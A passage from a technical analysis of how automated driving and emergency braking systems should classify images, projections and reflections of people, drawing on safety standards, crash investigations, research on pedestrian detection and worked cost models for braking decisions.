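| Figure projected on the road | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Reflection, with its source out of sight | Yes | No, but there is one where the person stands | The person, if they could reach the car's path |
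| Person behind glass | Yes, if the glass is clear enough | Yes | The person, if they could step out in time |
| Person lying on the road | Uncertain, because the outline is unusual | Yes | The person |
| Person standing against a poster | Yes, and so does any figure on the poster | Yes, but only the person | The person, if they could reach the car's path |
| Person of whom only an arm shows | Uncertain | Yes | The person, if they could reach the car's path |
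| Person too far away for depth to be measured | Yes, if the figure is sharp enough | Yes | The person, if they could reach the car's path in time |

A label shouldn't dictate the car's response. If pedestrians are defined by physical presence, someone waiting in a glass bus shelter and a customer deep inside a shop both qualify, and the software can report both while predicting different movements for them. If it removed the label from everyone behind glass, it would have to classify the person in the shelter as a pedestrian again when they stepped out.

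Borg and colleagues designed SMIRK to recognise only upright people, not people sitting or lying on the road. A limit like this belongs in the description of what the system can do. If developers put it in the definition of a pedestrian instead, a test would not record an error when the car drove towards someone lying in its lane.

When only a pedestrian's arm is visible, it is unclear which position the software should report. SMIRK's data requirements call for boxes that include the whole pedestrian. A simulator provides the exact position of every figure, but an annotator who sees an arm reaching out from behind a van has to guess where the body is. A requirement could avoid this guess by specifying the position of the nearest visible part, which is also the part the car would hit first.

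### What makes the label true, and what the system must measure

A requirement for "three-dimensional presence" can specify either when the label "pedestrian" is true or what the system must measure before it reports a pedestrian. Similarly, a fire alarm should sound when there is a fire, but its designer still has to decide how much smoke should trigger it.

The word "three-dimensional" does not affect whether a pedestrian label is true. The words "human body" and "present" already exclude images and mannequins, and every human body is three-dimensional. The word would not exclude mannequins on its own, because they are three-dimensional too.

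An engineer might nevertheless take the word to mean that the system should report a pedestrian only after measuring a solid shape. That rule would reject posters, but also many people. The stereo cameras in the earlier example could detect a half-metre gap between a person and a wall out to about 27 metres. If pedestrians were evenly spread between 5 and 50 metres ahead, about 51% of them would be beyond that distance and go unreported. SMIRK is allowed to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

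People close to the car could also fail the requirement, such as someone leaning against a poster or lying on the road. An arm may return too few points to show any shape. A reflection in a flat mirror, however, would pass.

A requirement that mentions only physical presence has the opposite weakness, because it sets no minimum for the evidence behind a report. A system could report a pedestrian from one blurred frame and still be right most of the time, because most figures on a street are real. Suppose a life-size poster appears in one of every 2,000 frames, and the system reports a pedestrian each time. That adds 0.05 percentage points to its rate of false positives per image, which is half of SMIRK's limit of 0.1%. The system could therefore meet the limit even if it braked for the same bus shelter poster every morning.

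Under ISO's 2019 edition, a system's response to a triggering event is acceptable only if dangerous behaviour is rare enough overall and no particular situation produces it systematically. A structure that always makes the emergency braking system brake too hard, for example, is unacceptable. A low average error rate is therefore not enough, and a requirement needs a separate limit on errors caused by images of people.

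SMIRK uses another kind of evidence rule, in which the camera software checks for a pedestrian only after radar detects an object. A figure projected onto open road should not make SMIRK brake, because the radar has nothing to detect. The rule also doesn't require measuring the shape of a distant body. But if the radar misses a real person, the camera software never checks for one.

A better approach is to require different evidence for reporting a pedestrian than for discarding one. The system can report a person from a clear camera detection, even if it can't measure depth. Failing to measure depth doesn't show that the figure is flat, so the system should discard the detection only if it has positive evidence that the figure is an image, such as a measured flat surface that continues past the figure's outline.

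### Pictures and reflections in the safety standards

ISO's 2019 edition describes drawings of a child running out, which some places put on the road to alert drivers. It points out that an illusion designed to fool people can also make a vision system detect an object that does not exist. It suggests two ways to prevent false braking. One is to analyse optical flow, the apparent movement of each part of the image between frames, since a drawing should move with the road surface. The other is to use radar, which would detect nothing standing there.

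This example addresses braking but not whether the drawn child counts as a pedestrian in a dataset or a test. It is also only guidance. Developers who claim compliance with the 2019 edition have to argue that they have met its stated objectives, and the examples only illustrate how.

The same edition warns developers about a component's high-confidence errors, because the rest of the system may ignore only low-confidence ones. A detector may make such an error when it mistakes a person in a sharp advert for a pedestrian. The edition gives less attention to reflected people than to drawn ones. A list of things that can disturb sensors includes glare and "poor-quality reflection", but neither describes a person reflected in a shop window.

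The 2022 edition replaced that document and extended its scope to all levels of driving automation. Neither edition's list of defined terms includes "pedestrian". In the current edition's definitions, ISO illustrates an insufficient specification with a system that can't handle an uncommon road sign because the specification doesn't include it. A specification that omits pictures of people is similar.

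ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers an area that ISO 21448 also covers but the older ISO 26262 did not. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) still presents ISO 21448 as a critical framework for the performance limits of AI components, including those that detect objects and predict pedestrians' intentions.

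UL 4600 covers the safety case for vehicles that operate without human supervision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. UL, the safety organisation behind the standard, says it does not prescribe any particular technology, so a developer who wants to require lidar or measured depth has to justify that choice independently. Following ISO 21448 is optional under UL 4600.

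The scope of UL 4600 is broad enough to include images of people without naming them. As reproduced by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, it includes malicious physical acts and changes in the types of object that vehicles encounter. The first seems to cover projecting a figure onto the road to stop cars, which ISO 21448 leaves out. The second could cover a city replacing paper posters with life-size video screens. The scope of the 2023 edition, published by ANSI, the American standards institute, also includes interactions with pedestrians in the safety case.

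The research discussed below identifies no clause in ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600 on pictures or reflections of people. A developer would be unwise to assume that complying with either document determines how the software should treat these pictures and reflections.

### Research on specifying pedestrians

Carmakers commonly test a system against written requirements. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023) explains that this is hard for learned software because developers seldom know its output in advance. Pictures of people are an easier case than most because developers can decide beforehand how a detector should classify them, even though nobody can predict how it will classify every poster.

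The 2019 position paper *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, by Rahimi, Guo and colleagues, uses "pedestrian" as its example of a concept that is hard to specify. It proposes that developers define the concepts of the field in which the software will work and build a widely accepted benchmark from them. Comparing the benchmark with the dataset and the trained model would then reveal gaps, such as a dataset with no people in wheelchairs when the benchmark lists them. The benchmark would reveal missing posters and reflections only if it also listed things that resemble pedestrians but are not pedestrians.

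In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) require a detector's results to hold up when an image changes by no more than people can cope with, according to studies of human perception. They demonstrated the approach on a leading detector. The approach deals with changes to an image, such as added blur, and would have to be extended to cover the difference between a picture and a body. Human performance would then set a strict target for bus adverts, which people rarely mistake for a person, but a lenient one for the drawing of a child on the road, which is designed to fool people.

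In 2020, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues worked out detailed requirements for one function in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. They argued that explicit, concrete safety requirements should guide the assurance of a learned detector. Borg and colleagues adapted many of those requirements for SMIRK.

SMIRK's data show that a detailed specification can still omit pictures of people. Borg and colleagues generated 4,928 simulated scenarios with people in them and 100 with objects that the system should reject, namely spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. These shapes don't look like people, so rejecting them is not evidence that the system would reject a poster of a person. The researchers concluded that using a simulator limits validity, especially for such negative examples.

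According to the survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins, 2025), people must understand safety requirements correctly, the wording must support the development of the learned component, and developers must be able to show that the requirements are sufficient and valid. The phrase "three-dimensional presence" is easy to misunderstand, because one engineer may read it as a description of a person and another as an instruction to fit lidar.

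### Improving a weak requirement

A first draft might read:

> The software shall detect pedestrians and shall not react to pictures of people.

The draft gives a tester little basis for failing a system, because it does not define "pedestrian" or "react", or give a distance. A car could even comply by ignoring both the advert and the bus it is on. The numbers in the improvements below are illustrations, not recommended limits.

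The definition should come first:

> A pedestrian is a human body physically present outside a vehicle, in any posture, on foot or in a wheelchair, and at least partly visible. A picture, projection or reflection of a person is not a pedestrian.

This definition settles what annotators should label and testers should count. It includes people lying on the road and people behind glass, and it does not mention depth. Cyclists and other riders would have their own class.

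The next addition covers range and position:

> The software shall report at least 99% of pedestrians within 60 metres who are on the road or within 3 metres of its edge. It shall locate the nearest visible part of each person to within 0.5 metres sideways and 5% of the distance ahead.

The sideways limit is tighter because a person's sideways position determines whether they are in the car's lane. Under this limit, a misplaced reflection also counts as an error, as in the earlier shopfront example, where the reflection appeared 3 metres to the side of the real pedestrian.

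The requirement needs a shorter range for people who are mostly hidden. In a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, an arm 70 centimetres long and 10 centimetres wide covers about 14 by 2 pixels at 60 metres, which is too little to recognise. At 15 metres it covers about 56 by 8 pixels. The requirement could apply the 60-metre range to people who are at least half visible and a 15-metre range to the rest.

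A third addition limits false reports:

> Images of people shall cause unnecessary braking on no more than 1% of passes. No single image shall cause it on more than one pass in 20.

The second sentence follows ISO's point about systematic errors. Without that sentence, a fleet could meet the 1% limit even if every car braked at the same poster.

The requirement must also state when the software may remove a detection:

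> The software may discard a detection as an image only if two independent measurements identify it as an image in at least five successive frames. Missing or imprecise depth does not count as such a measurement.

For a bus advert, one measurement might show that the figure is on a flat surface that continues past its outline, and the other might show that the figure moves exactly as the bus does. Two neural networks that analyse the same camera frame would not be independent, because one misleading frame could cause both to make errors.

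Requiring two measurements to agree before a system dismisses a detection as an image protects people, but it also means the system will mistake more posters for pedestrians. Suppose each measurement recognises 90% of posters and wrongly identifies 1% of people as images. If their errors are unrelated, both will identify 81% of posters and 0.01% of people as images. Rain or darkness could affect both measurements at once, and the system would then dismiss more than 0.01% of people.

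The measurements must also come from the figure itself, or a poster behind a real person could count as evidence that the person is not physically present. If some points on the figure lie clearly in front of the poster, the software should keep the detection.

Removing the label must not remove anything solid:

> When the software discards an image, it shall still treat the surface showing the image as an obstacle. If the image is a reflection, it shall also record that a person may be nearby.

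A car must still avoid a bus after its software recognises that the passenger on the bus's rear panel is a photograph. It must also avoid a cardboard cut-out in the lane. If someone is carrying a life-size photograph across the road, the car must avoid the photograph, and the person behind it is a pedestrian as soon as any part of them is visible.

SMIRK brakes only for pedestrians, and Borg and colleagues assume that the car has other functions for other hazards, such as large animals. Under this rule, a car without those functions could fail to brake for an object with a picture of a person on it, because SMIRK would correctly classify the figure as a picture.

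The last addition covers figures that the software can't yet classify:

> The software shall report a figure as an unconfirmed pedestrian until it can determine whether the figure is a person. If the figure is in the car's path or could enter it, the car shall slow gently and remain able to stop before reaching the figure.

Slowing early gives the sensors more time. If a car travelling at 50 km/h detects a figure 60 metres ahead and slows at 2 metres per second squared, it reaches 30 km/h after about 31 metres, when it is 29 metres from the figure. With the same half-second delay and hard braking as in the earlier example, it now needs about 9 metres to stop instead of 21. The example stereo cameras can detect the gap between a person and a wall from 27 metres away, so the car has about 2.1 seconds to use that measurement before it must brake hard, compared with 0.4 seconds at 50 km/h.

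This works for an automated driving system, which controls the car's speed all the time. An emergency braking system acts only when a collision is close, so it can't slow the car while the figure is still 60 metres away. It could warn the driver and prepare the brakes while it gathers evidence, but if the figure is still unconfirmed at the last moment for braking, it has to decide whether to brake anyway.

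## How should unnecessary braking be weighed against ignoring a real person?

A car that must decide whether to brake before it has classified a figure may brake for a picture or keep driving towards a person. Driving towards a person is far worse, but a needless stop can also hurt someone, and needless stops may be much more common. The best balance depends on how much harm each mistake does and how likely the figure is to be real. Most of the evidence about that harm comes from incidents that, as far as anyone knows, did not involve images of people.

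### Complaints about Tesla and Honda

In February 2022, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened investigations into unexplained braking by cars from two makers. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), which opened the Tesla investigation, listed 354 complaints and no crashes among an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The complaints concerned driver-assistance functions such as Autopilot and adaptive cruise control, not automatic emergency braking.

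The regulator closed the case on 29 June 2026 without any action by Tesla. By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Owners had sent the regulator 1,182 complaints, and Tesla had supplied 25,731 reports. None involved a known crash or injury.

Complaints typically described a car losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop. If a car loses 15 mph in two seconds, a following car that holds its speed closes 6.7 metres of a two-second gap, which is about 63 metres at 70 mph. NHTSA also concluded that the following cars did not lose enough distance to cause a collision.

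Many of the complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Some of Tesla's data was also consistent with an effect from its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla's software updates may explain part of the fall, but complaints had also followed publicity, so they are a poor measure of how often the cars braked unnecessarily. The regulator added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

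The Honda investigations concern AEB and include reported crashes. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) began with 278 complaints and six reported crashes among an estimated 1.7 million Accords and CR-Vs. In April 2024, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, and added later model years. By then it had received 1,294 complaints, 31 alleging a crash and 50 an injury. After adding reports from other sources and removing duplicates, it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to the alleged defect.

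A second engineering analysis covers about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) counts 475 reports, three of which allege a crash. Its table lists three injury incidents, but its text mentions two. Honda told the regulator that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal.

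Both documents open an analysis, and neither concludes that the cars are defective. Honda has also faced a class action over the braking, and Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026) reports that a federal jury rejected the contract claims. The verdict doesn't establish how often the cars braked unnecessarily.

The two makers' records suggest that the harm of needless braking depends on how the car brakes. Tesla's cars slowed somewhat on fast roads, and drivers could cancel the braking with the accelerator, whereas AEB brakes hard and gives the driver behind less time to react. The comparison is rough because the Honda crashes are mostly allegations. Owners whose cars were hit from behind also have more reason to complain than those who were only startled, so the 31 crashes among 1,294 complaints (2.4%) probably overstate how often needless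 braking ends in a crash.

Neither investigation is known to involve an image of a person, although the records are too coarse to rule it out.

### The Gothenburg bus

On 25 May 2026, a self-driving bus in Gothenburg, Sweden, braked hard and a tram hit it from behind, about an hour after the bus had started carrying passengers. The Turkish company Karsan built the bus, Adastec supplied the automated driving system, and Vy ran the service for Västtrafik, the regional transport authority. Sustainable Bus' *Karsan autonomous bus involved in Gothenburg tram collision* reports that Västtrafik's spokesman told Reuters "the bus braked and was hit by the tram".

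The fullest account comes from Vy's internal investigation, summarised in The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving automated systems. An amphibious tour bus was coming the other way, and the safety driver braked lightly. When the tour bus came near the middle of the road, the automated system braked hard, stopping from 27 km/h in 2.84 seconds. A tram travelling about 12 metres behind at 28 km/h hit the automated bus at about 22 km/h. Nobody was seriously hurt.

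In this crash, the system braked for a real tour bus, perhaps harder than it needed to, so this wasn't phantom braking. No image of a person is known to have played a part. Karsan said that the system had worked as designed and that the tram had followed too closely. According to Vy's report, the tram probably hadn't kept enough distance, but the hard braking may also have disrupted traffic.

The braking was moderate for an emergency stop. The bus stopped from 27 km/h in 2.84 seconds, an average deceleration of 2.6 metres per second squared, compared with about 7 for a car braking hard. If the bus slowed steadily, it travelled another 10.7 metres, which left the tram 22.7 metres to stop. A tram driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have covered half that distance before braking. The harm done by a needless stop therefore depends on what is behind the vehicle, which a forward-facing detector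 cannot detect.

After the crash, the Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, withdrew the permit for the Gothenburg bus trial. Omni's *Självkörande buss i Göteborg får tillståndet indraget efter krock* quotes an investigator at the agency as saying that the crash contributed to the decision but was not the only reason. The agency had already found problems with the bus's behaviour in certain traffic situations and with the safety driver's ability to intervene, according to magyarbusz.info's *Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project* (2026). Västtrafik later gave up the pilot. In Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss*, the project manager calls city-centre traffic too complex for today's technology.

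### The one-second delay in Tempe

Developers can reduce unnecessary braking by making the system slower to react, but this can endanger real pedestrians. The best-known example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. Uber's experimental automated system was driving, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if needed.

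The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*:

- The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h).
- Over the next four seconds, the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and switched between these classes several times. After each switch, it no longer used her earlier positions to predict her path.
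- With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised that a collision was imminent, and a one-second "action suppression" began.
- With 0.2 seconds left, the suppression ended, and the system sounded a warning and began to slow the car gradually.
- The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Uber had introduced action suppression, a one-second delay before hard braking or swerving, because its software raised false alarms that could have made the car do either unnecessarily. During that second, the system checked the hazard again and the operator had a chance to take over. The system then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it warned the operator and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have softened the impact.

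When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. I estimate roughly that full braking at 7 metres per second squared from that point would still not have prevented the collision. It would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h if the brakes had worked instantly, or to about 50 km/h with the half-second delay used in earlier examples.

To stop in time, the car would have had to start responding about 38 metres away, or 1.9 seconds before the impact. The radar had detected her well before that, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and was not designed to account for people crossing away from a marked crossing. The failure to classify her and predict her path therefore mattered more than the suppression did.

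The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against the complacency that automation encourages. They also included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and the state's insufficient oversight of testing. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Uber removed the action suppression after the crash.

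The car did not classify Herzberg as an image, so the case is not direct evidence about filters for posters. But the suppression involved the same tradeoff: slower responses to real hazards in exchange for fewer reactions to false ones. It also relied on an operator who was supposed to be watching. A safety assessment that treated the delay and the human backup as separate protections would have missed that they could fail together, as they did here.

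### How likely must it be that the figure is real?

A simple model of the choice compares two expected losses. Let p be the probability that the figure is a real person in the car's path, C_b the loss from braking needlessly, and C_m the loss from not braking for a person. The model assigns no loss to correct decisions.

If the car brakes, it makes a mistake only when the figure is an image, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_b. If it doesn't brake, it makes a mistake only when the figure is real, so the expected cost is p × C_m. Braking is the better choice when

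(1 − p) × C_b < p × C_m

which rearranges to

p > C_b / (C_b + C_m)

A vehicle should brake when the probability that a figure is a real person exceeds a threshold, which depends only on how bad failing to brake for a person is relative to a needless stop. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

| Cost of not braking for a person, counted in needless stops | Brake when the probability of a real person exceeds |
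|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

If ignoring a real person is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, a car should brake even for a figure that is 99.8% certain to be a poster. A car that ignored 1,000 such figures would, on average, avoid 998 unnecessary stops but drive at two people.

Engineers have to calibrate a detector's confidence scores before applying the threshold to them, because a raw score of 0.001 doesn't mean that one in 1,000 figures with that score is a person. They do this by checking how often figures with a given score turn out to be people. Calibration takes a lot of data when the probabilities are this low, since only about five of 5,000 figures with a true probability of 0.1% would be people.

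### What goes into the cost ratio

The ratio of 1,000 is an assumption, and the true value varies by street. C_m is lower than the full cost of a fatal collision because many people whom a car fails to notice will step back or finish crossing before it arrives. C_b covers the startled passengers, the lost time and the risk of a rear-end collision.

As an invented example, suppose a car would hit one in 20 of the people it ignored, one in 1,000 needless hard stops causes a rear-end crash, and such a crash does a fiftieth as much harm as hitting a pedestrian. If hitting a pedestrian counts as one unit of harm, C_m is 0.05 and C_b is 0.00002, so the ratio is 2,500. In heavy traffic, where one needless stop in 50 might cause a crash, C_b rises to 0.0004 and the ratio falls to 125. This raises the threshold for braking from 0.04% to 0.8%.

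A car with rear-facing sensors could brake more readily when nothing is close behind it. The Gothenburg bus, with a tram 12 metres behind it, would have been a case for braking less readily. However, a pedestrian would then get less protection because somebody else is following too closely.

A more basic objection is that the calculation treats the two kinds of harm as interchangeable, even though different people bear them. Needless braking mostly affects the car's passengers, who chose to ride in it, and people in the vehicles behind, who can keep a longer gap. A missed detection endangers a pedestrian who did not agree to the risk and has no protection. Adding up many small annoyances until they outweigh a death also seems wrong to many people.

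Developers can respect this objection by first setting a strict limit on missed people, then reducing needless braking as far as that limit allows. The limit still implies a relative weight for the two errors, because no system can reduce its misses to zero without braking for almost everything. But setting the limit first prevents a team from accepting a few more missed pedestrians in exchange for a smoother ride.

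### A filter applied to 1,000 figures

The same reasoning applies to whether a filter for images of people is worth having. On smartphone pictures, the planarity test of Gomez-Donoso and colleagues rejected 26 of 30 depictions of people and wrongly discarded one of 46 real people.

Suppose a car meets 1,000 figures that would each make it react, of which 900 are images and 100 are people, and that it ignores whatever the filter discards. The filter then prevents 900 × 26/30 = 780 needless reactions and discards 100 × 1/46 ≈ 2.17 people. That is about 360 needless reactions prevented for each person discarded, so the filter is worth using only if missing a person is less than about 360 times as bad as reacting needlessly.

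If ignoring a real person is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the filter does more harm than good. At that ratio, the car should brake for a figure when the chance that it is a real person is above 0.1%. Of the 782 figures that the filter discards, 0.28% are real people, so the car should have braked for these figures.

The result depends heavily on how many images the car meets for each real person. With these error rates, the break-even ratio is about 40 times that number.

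| Images | People | Needless reactions prevented | People discarded | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 858 | 0.2 | 3,950 |
| 900 | 100 | 780 | 2.2 | 360 |
| 500 | 500 | 433 | 10.9 | 40 |
| 100 | 900 | 87 | 19.6 | 4 |

A filter that ignores figures it judges to be pictures would be indefensible on a busy shopping street, where most figures are people. It could only be useful where most of the figures that would make the car brake are pictures, by a wide margin, as may be true on the backs of buses. Even there, a system that has learned that figures behind buses are nearly always adverts will be more likely to ignore a passenger who gets off and walks round the back.

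The small sample adds as much uncertainty as the base rate does. The error rate for people is based on the filter discarding one person out of 46. If it had discarded two, the break-even ratio would have halved to about 180, and if it had discarded none, the filter would have seemed risk-free. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06% to 11.5% (a 95% confidence interval). For 900 images and 100 people, that puts the break-even ratio between about 68 and 14,000, which is too wide a range for deciding whether to fit the filter to a car.

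In the Sydney recordings, the program discarded three of 185 people, or 1.6%. That gives a break-even ratio of about 480 and narrows the plausible range somewhat, to roughly 170 to 2,300. This assumes the filter would have rejected pictures in Sydney as often as it did in the smartphone scenes, which nobody tested. A ratio of 1,000 lies inside both ranges, so the data don't show whether the filter would help or harm.

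Uncertainty about the rejection rate for depictions matters much less. If the true rate were 70% or 95% instead of 87%, the break-even ratio would be 290 or 390. A team with a limited budget for testing the filter should therefore spend most of it on testing how the filter handles real people.

The draft requirement in the previous section, that two independent measurements agree before a figure is discarded, changes the result far more than a better rejection rate would. In that example, the two measurements together identified 81% of posters and 0.01% of people as images. Among 900 images and 100 people, this prevents 729 needless reactions and discards 0.01 people, so the break-even ratio is about 73,000. If darkness or rain made both measurements fail together for one person in 1,000, the ratio would drop to about 7,300.

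### Driver assistance and driverless cars

The right balance also depends on whether somebody is driving. Braun and colleagues wrote in 2019 that detecting about 90% of people is acceptable for driver assistance as long as the system gives essentially no false alarms. They said self-driving vehicles need to do significantly better because no driver is available.

With a driver at the wheel, a figure that triggers AEB is less likely to be a real person, because AEB acts late, when an attentive driver would already have braked for one. A driver who is still not braking has either missed someone or seen that the figure is a poster. Suppose drivers have dealt with 99 of the 100 people in the earlier example and correctly ignored all 900 images. AEB is then left with one person among 901 figures. The filter would still prevent 780 needless reactions but would discard only 0.02 people on average,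 so its break-even ratio rises from 360 to about 36,000.

The same filter could therefore be reasonable in an AEB system but dangerous in a robotaxi. A robotaxi has to handle all 100 people itself, so it should need much stronger evidence before it ignores a human figure.

The argument depends on drivers paying attention. If they dealt with only half of the people, the break-even ratio would be about 720, and the filter would no longer be justified at a ratio of 1,000. In the Tempe crash, the operator wasn't watching the road, even though that was her job. An AEB matters most when the driver is distracted, and its developers can't assume 99% attention at those moments. With a camera that monitors the driver's eyes, the AEB could brake more readily when the driver is looking away.

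Human backup drivers also can't be relied on to cancel a needless stop. Tesla's drivers usually did so by pressing the accelerator, but they had a second or more on an open road. In Gothenburg, the safety driver was supposed to take control in critical situations, but Vy's investigation found that this had not happened, magyarbusz.info reports.

False alarms can also reduce the safety benefit of driver assistance over time, because an owner who tires of them may switch off the AEB if the car allows it. A robotaxi's passengers can't switch off its pedestrian detection, but they can stop using the service, and a regulator can withdraw its permit.

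### Slowing down while the evidence comes in

The analysis so far has given the car only two choices, but it could also slow gently and check again, as the draft requirement specifies. Whether this works depends on how early the car starts to slow, because waiting at the last moment is very dangerous if the person is real.

In the earlier examples, a car at 50 km/h needed about 21 metres to stop. The table shows what happens if the car is exactly that far from a person and waits for more evidence before responding.

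| Extra waiting time | Distance travelled meanwhile | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| One frame at 30 frames a second | 0.5 m | 9 km/h |
| Five frames | 2.3 m | 20 km/h |
| Half a second | 6.9 m | 35 km/h |
| One second | 13.9 m | 50 km/h |

Waiting for five frames delays braking by only a sixth of a second, but a car that would have stopped just short of the person then hits them at 20 km/h. If the car waits a full second, it reaches the person before its brakes take effect. A car that dismisses a figure only after five matching frames must therefore collect those frames while it still has room to stop. If it can't, it should treat the figure as real.

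If the car starts slowing earlier, it has much more time to check whether the figure is a real person before it has to brake hard. Suppose the car is still 40 metres away and slows at 2 metres per second squared for one second. Its speed falls to 43 km/h, and it is then 27 metres from the figure and needs 16 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of about 11 metres. If it had held its speed, the margin would be only about 5 metres. Most of the nearly 6 metres gained comes from the slower car's shorter stopping distance. The car can then collect about 28 more frames before it has to brake hard, compared with about 12 if it hadn't slowed.

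If the figure turns out to be a poster, a car that slowed gently and then regains its speed at 1 metre per second squared ends up only 3 metres, or about 0.2 seconds, behind where it would have been. An emergency stop from the same speed would put it about 110 metres, or 8 seconds, behind. With one such poster every 300 metres, gentle slowing would add about 1% to the journey time.

The difference is larger for the vehicle behind. Suppose it follows at 12 metres, which is too close at 50 km/h, and its driver takes a second to react. If the car in front makes an emergency stop, the following vehicle hits it at about 19 km/h, even if it brakes just as hard. If the car in front slows gently for one second, the gap shrinks by only a metre in that time. The Tesla complaints partly support this, since those cars lost more speed than in the gentle example and the regulator still found no collisions.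 They also show that drivers find such slowing alarming when they can't see a reason for it.

Gentle slowing causes little disruption only if the car can stop slowing once it recognises that the figure is not a person. The Gothenburg bus slowed at an average of 2.6 metres per second squared, not much more than the gentle rate here, but it continued to a standstill. A car that never gets clear enough evidence that a poster is not a person would also stop, because slowing at 2 metres per second squared brings it to a halt after 48 metres. The sensors therefore need a realistic chance of classifying the figure as the car approaches.

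Adding the third choice to the cost comparison changes the thresholds. Let C_s be the cost of slowing gently for an image, and r the share of C_m that remains when the car slows gently for a real person, because it may still recognise the person too late. Slowing is better than doing nothing when

p / (1 − p) > C_s / ((1 − r) × C_m)

and braking hard is better than slowing when

p / (1 − p) > (C_b − C_s) / (r × C_m)

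Suppose ignoring a real person does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless emergency stop (C_m = 1,000 C_b), gentle slowing does a fiftieth as much harm as that stop, and 30% of the harm to a real person remains if the car only slows gently. The car should then ignore a figure only if the probability that it is real is below about 0.003%. It should slow gently if the probability is between 0.003% and 0.33%, and brake hard if it is higher.

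In the example with 900 images and 100 people, a figure that the planarity test classifies as flat has a 0.28% chance of being a real person. The car should brake hard if its only alternative is to ignore the figure, but if it can also slow gently and gather more evidence, it should do that instead. The test can therefore justify braking less hard, but not ignoring the figure. The margin is narrow, because if gentle slowing left half of the harm instead of 30%, the threshold for hard braking would fall to about 0.2%, below the 0.28% chance, and the car should brake hard.

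Uber's action suppression also gave the system a second to check a hazard, but the car did not brake for the hazard during that second. Its sensors had detected Herzberg when she was roughly 110 metres away. A car slowing at 2 metres per second squared from 44 mph stops in about 97 metres, so gentle braking might have been enough if it had begun almost immediately after the first detection. A car that slowed like that for every unclassified object at that distance would be unusable in traffic. But a system could slow for an object whose classification keeps changing as it nears the car's path, since the changes are a sign that the software has not reliably identified the object.

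## How can tests show that images are rejected and people are not?

A test has to check both that the car ignores an image of a person and that it still brakes for a real person next to the image, because a system that discards images can fail at either. Regulators already test whether cars brake for dummies, and some also test for needless braking. The needless-braking tests with published details use steel plates and parked cars, not pictures of people.

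### Official tests for needless braking

The US standard for AEB on new cars and light trucks is FMVSS 127. The text in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* contains two tests for false activation, both in daylight at 80 km/h:

- The car drives over a steel plate 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick, like those that road crews lay over trenches.
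- The car drives between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart.

Testers do each run with and without pressing the brake pedal. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to the deceleration the pedal alone would produce. A car that slowed at 2 metres per second squared, the gentle rate in the earlier examples, would pass.

Neither test includes a picture, projection or reflection of a person. Adding a poster would reveal little about whether a car rejects images, because the standard requires braking for pedestrians only below 73 km/h. A car could therefore pass the tests at 80 km/h with its pedestrian function inactive.

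The standard's pedestrian tests run at lower speeds and use adult and child dummies that cross the road, stand in it or walk along it. But testers must keep other objects at least 7.4 metres from either side of the car's path unless the test calls for them. That rules out a bus-shelter advert at the kerb, so the tests can't show whether a car would recognise a dummy standing in front of such an advert.

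Carmakers must comply with the automatic emergency braking standard from September 2029. On 24 November 2026 the regulator proposed moving the date to September 2031, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The regulator also asked for data on false-positive braking. The carmakers' trade group sued over the standard in January 2025, and National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court put the case on hold the next month. The group argues that the standard would make cars behave erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

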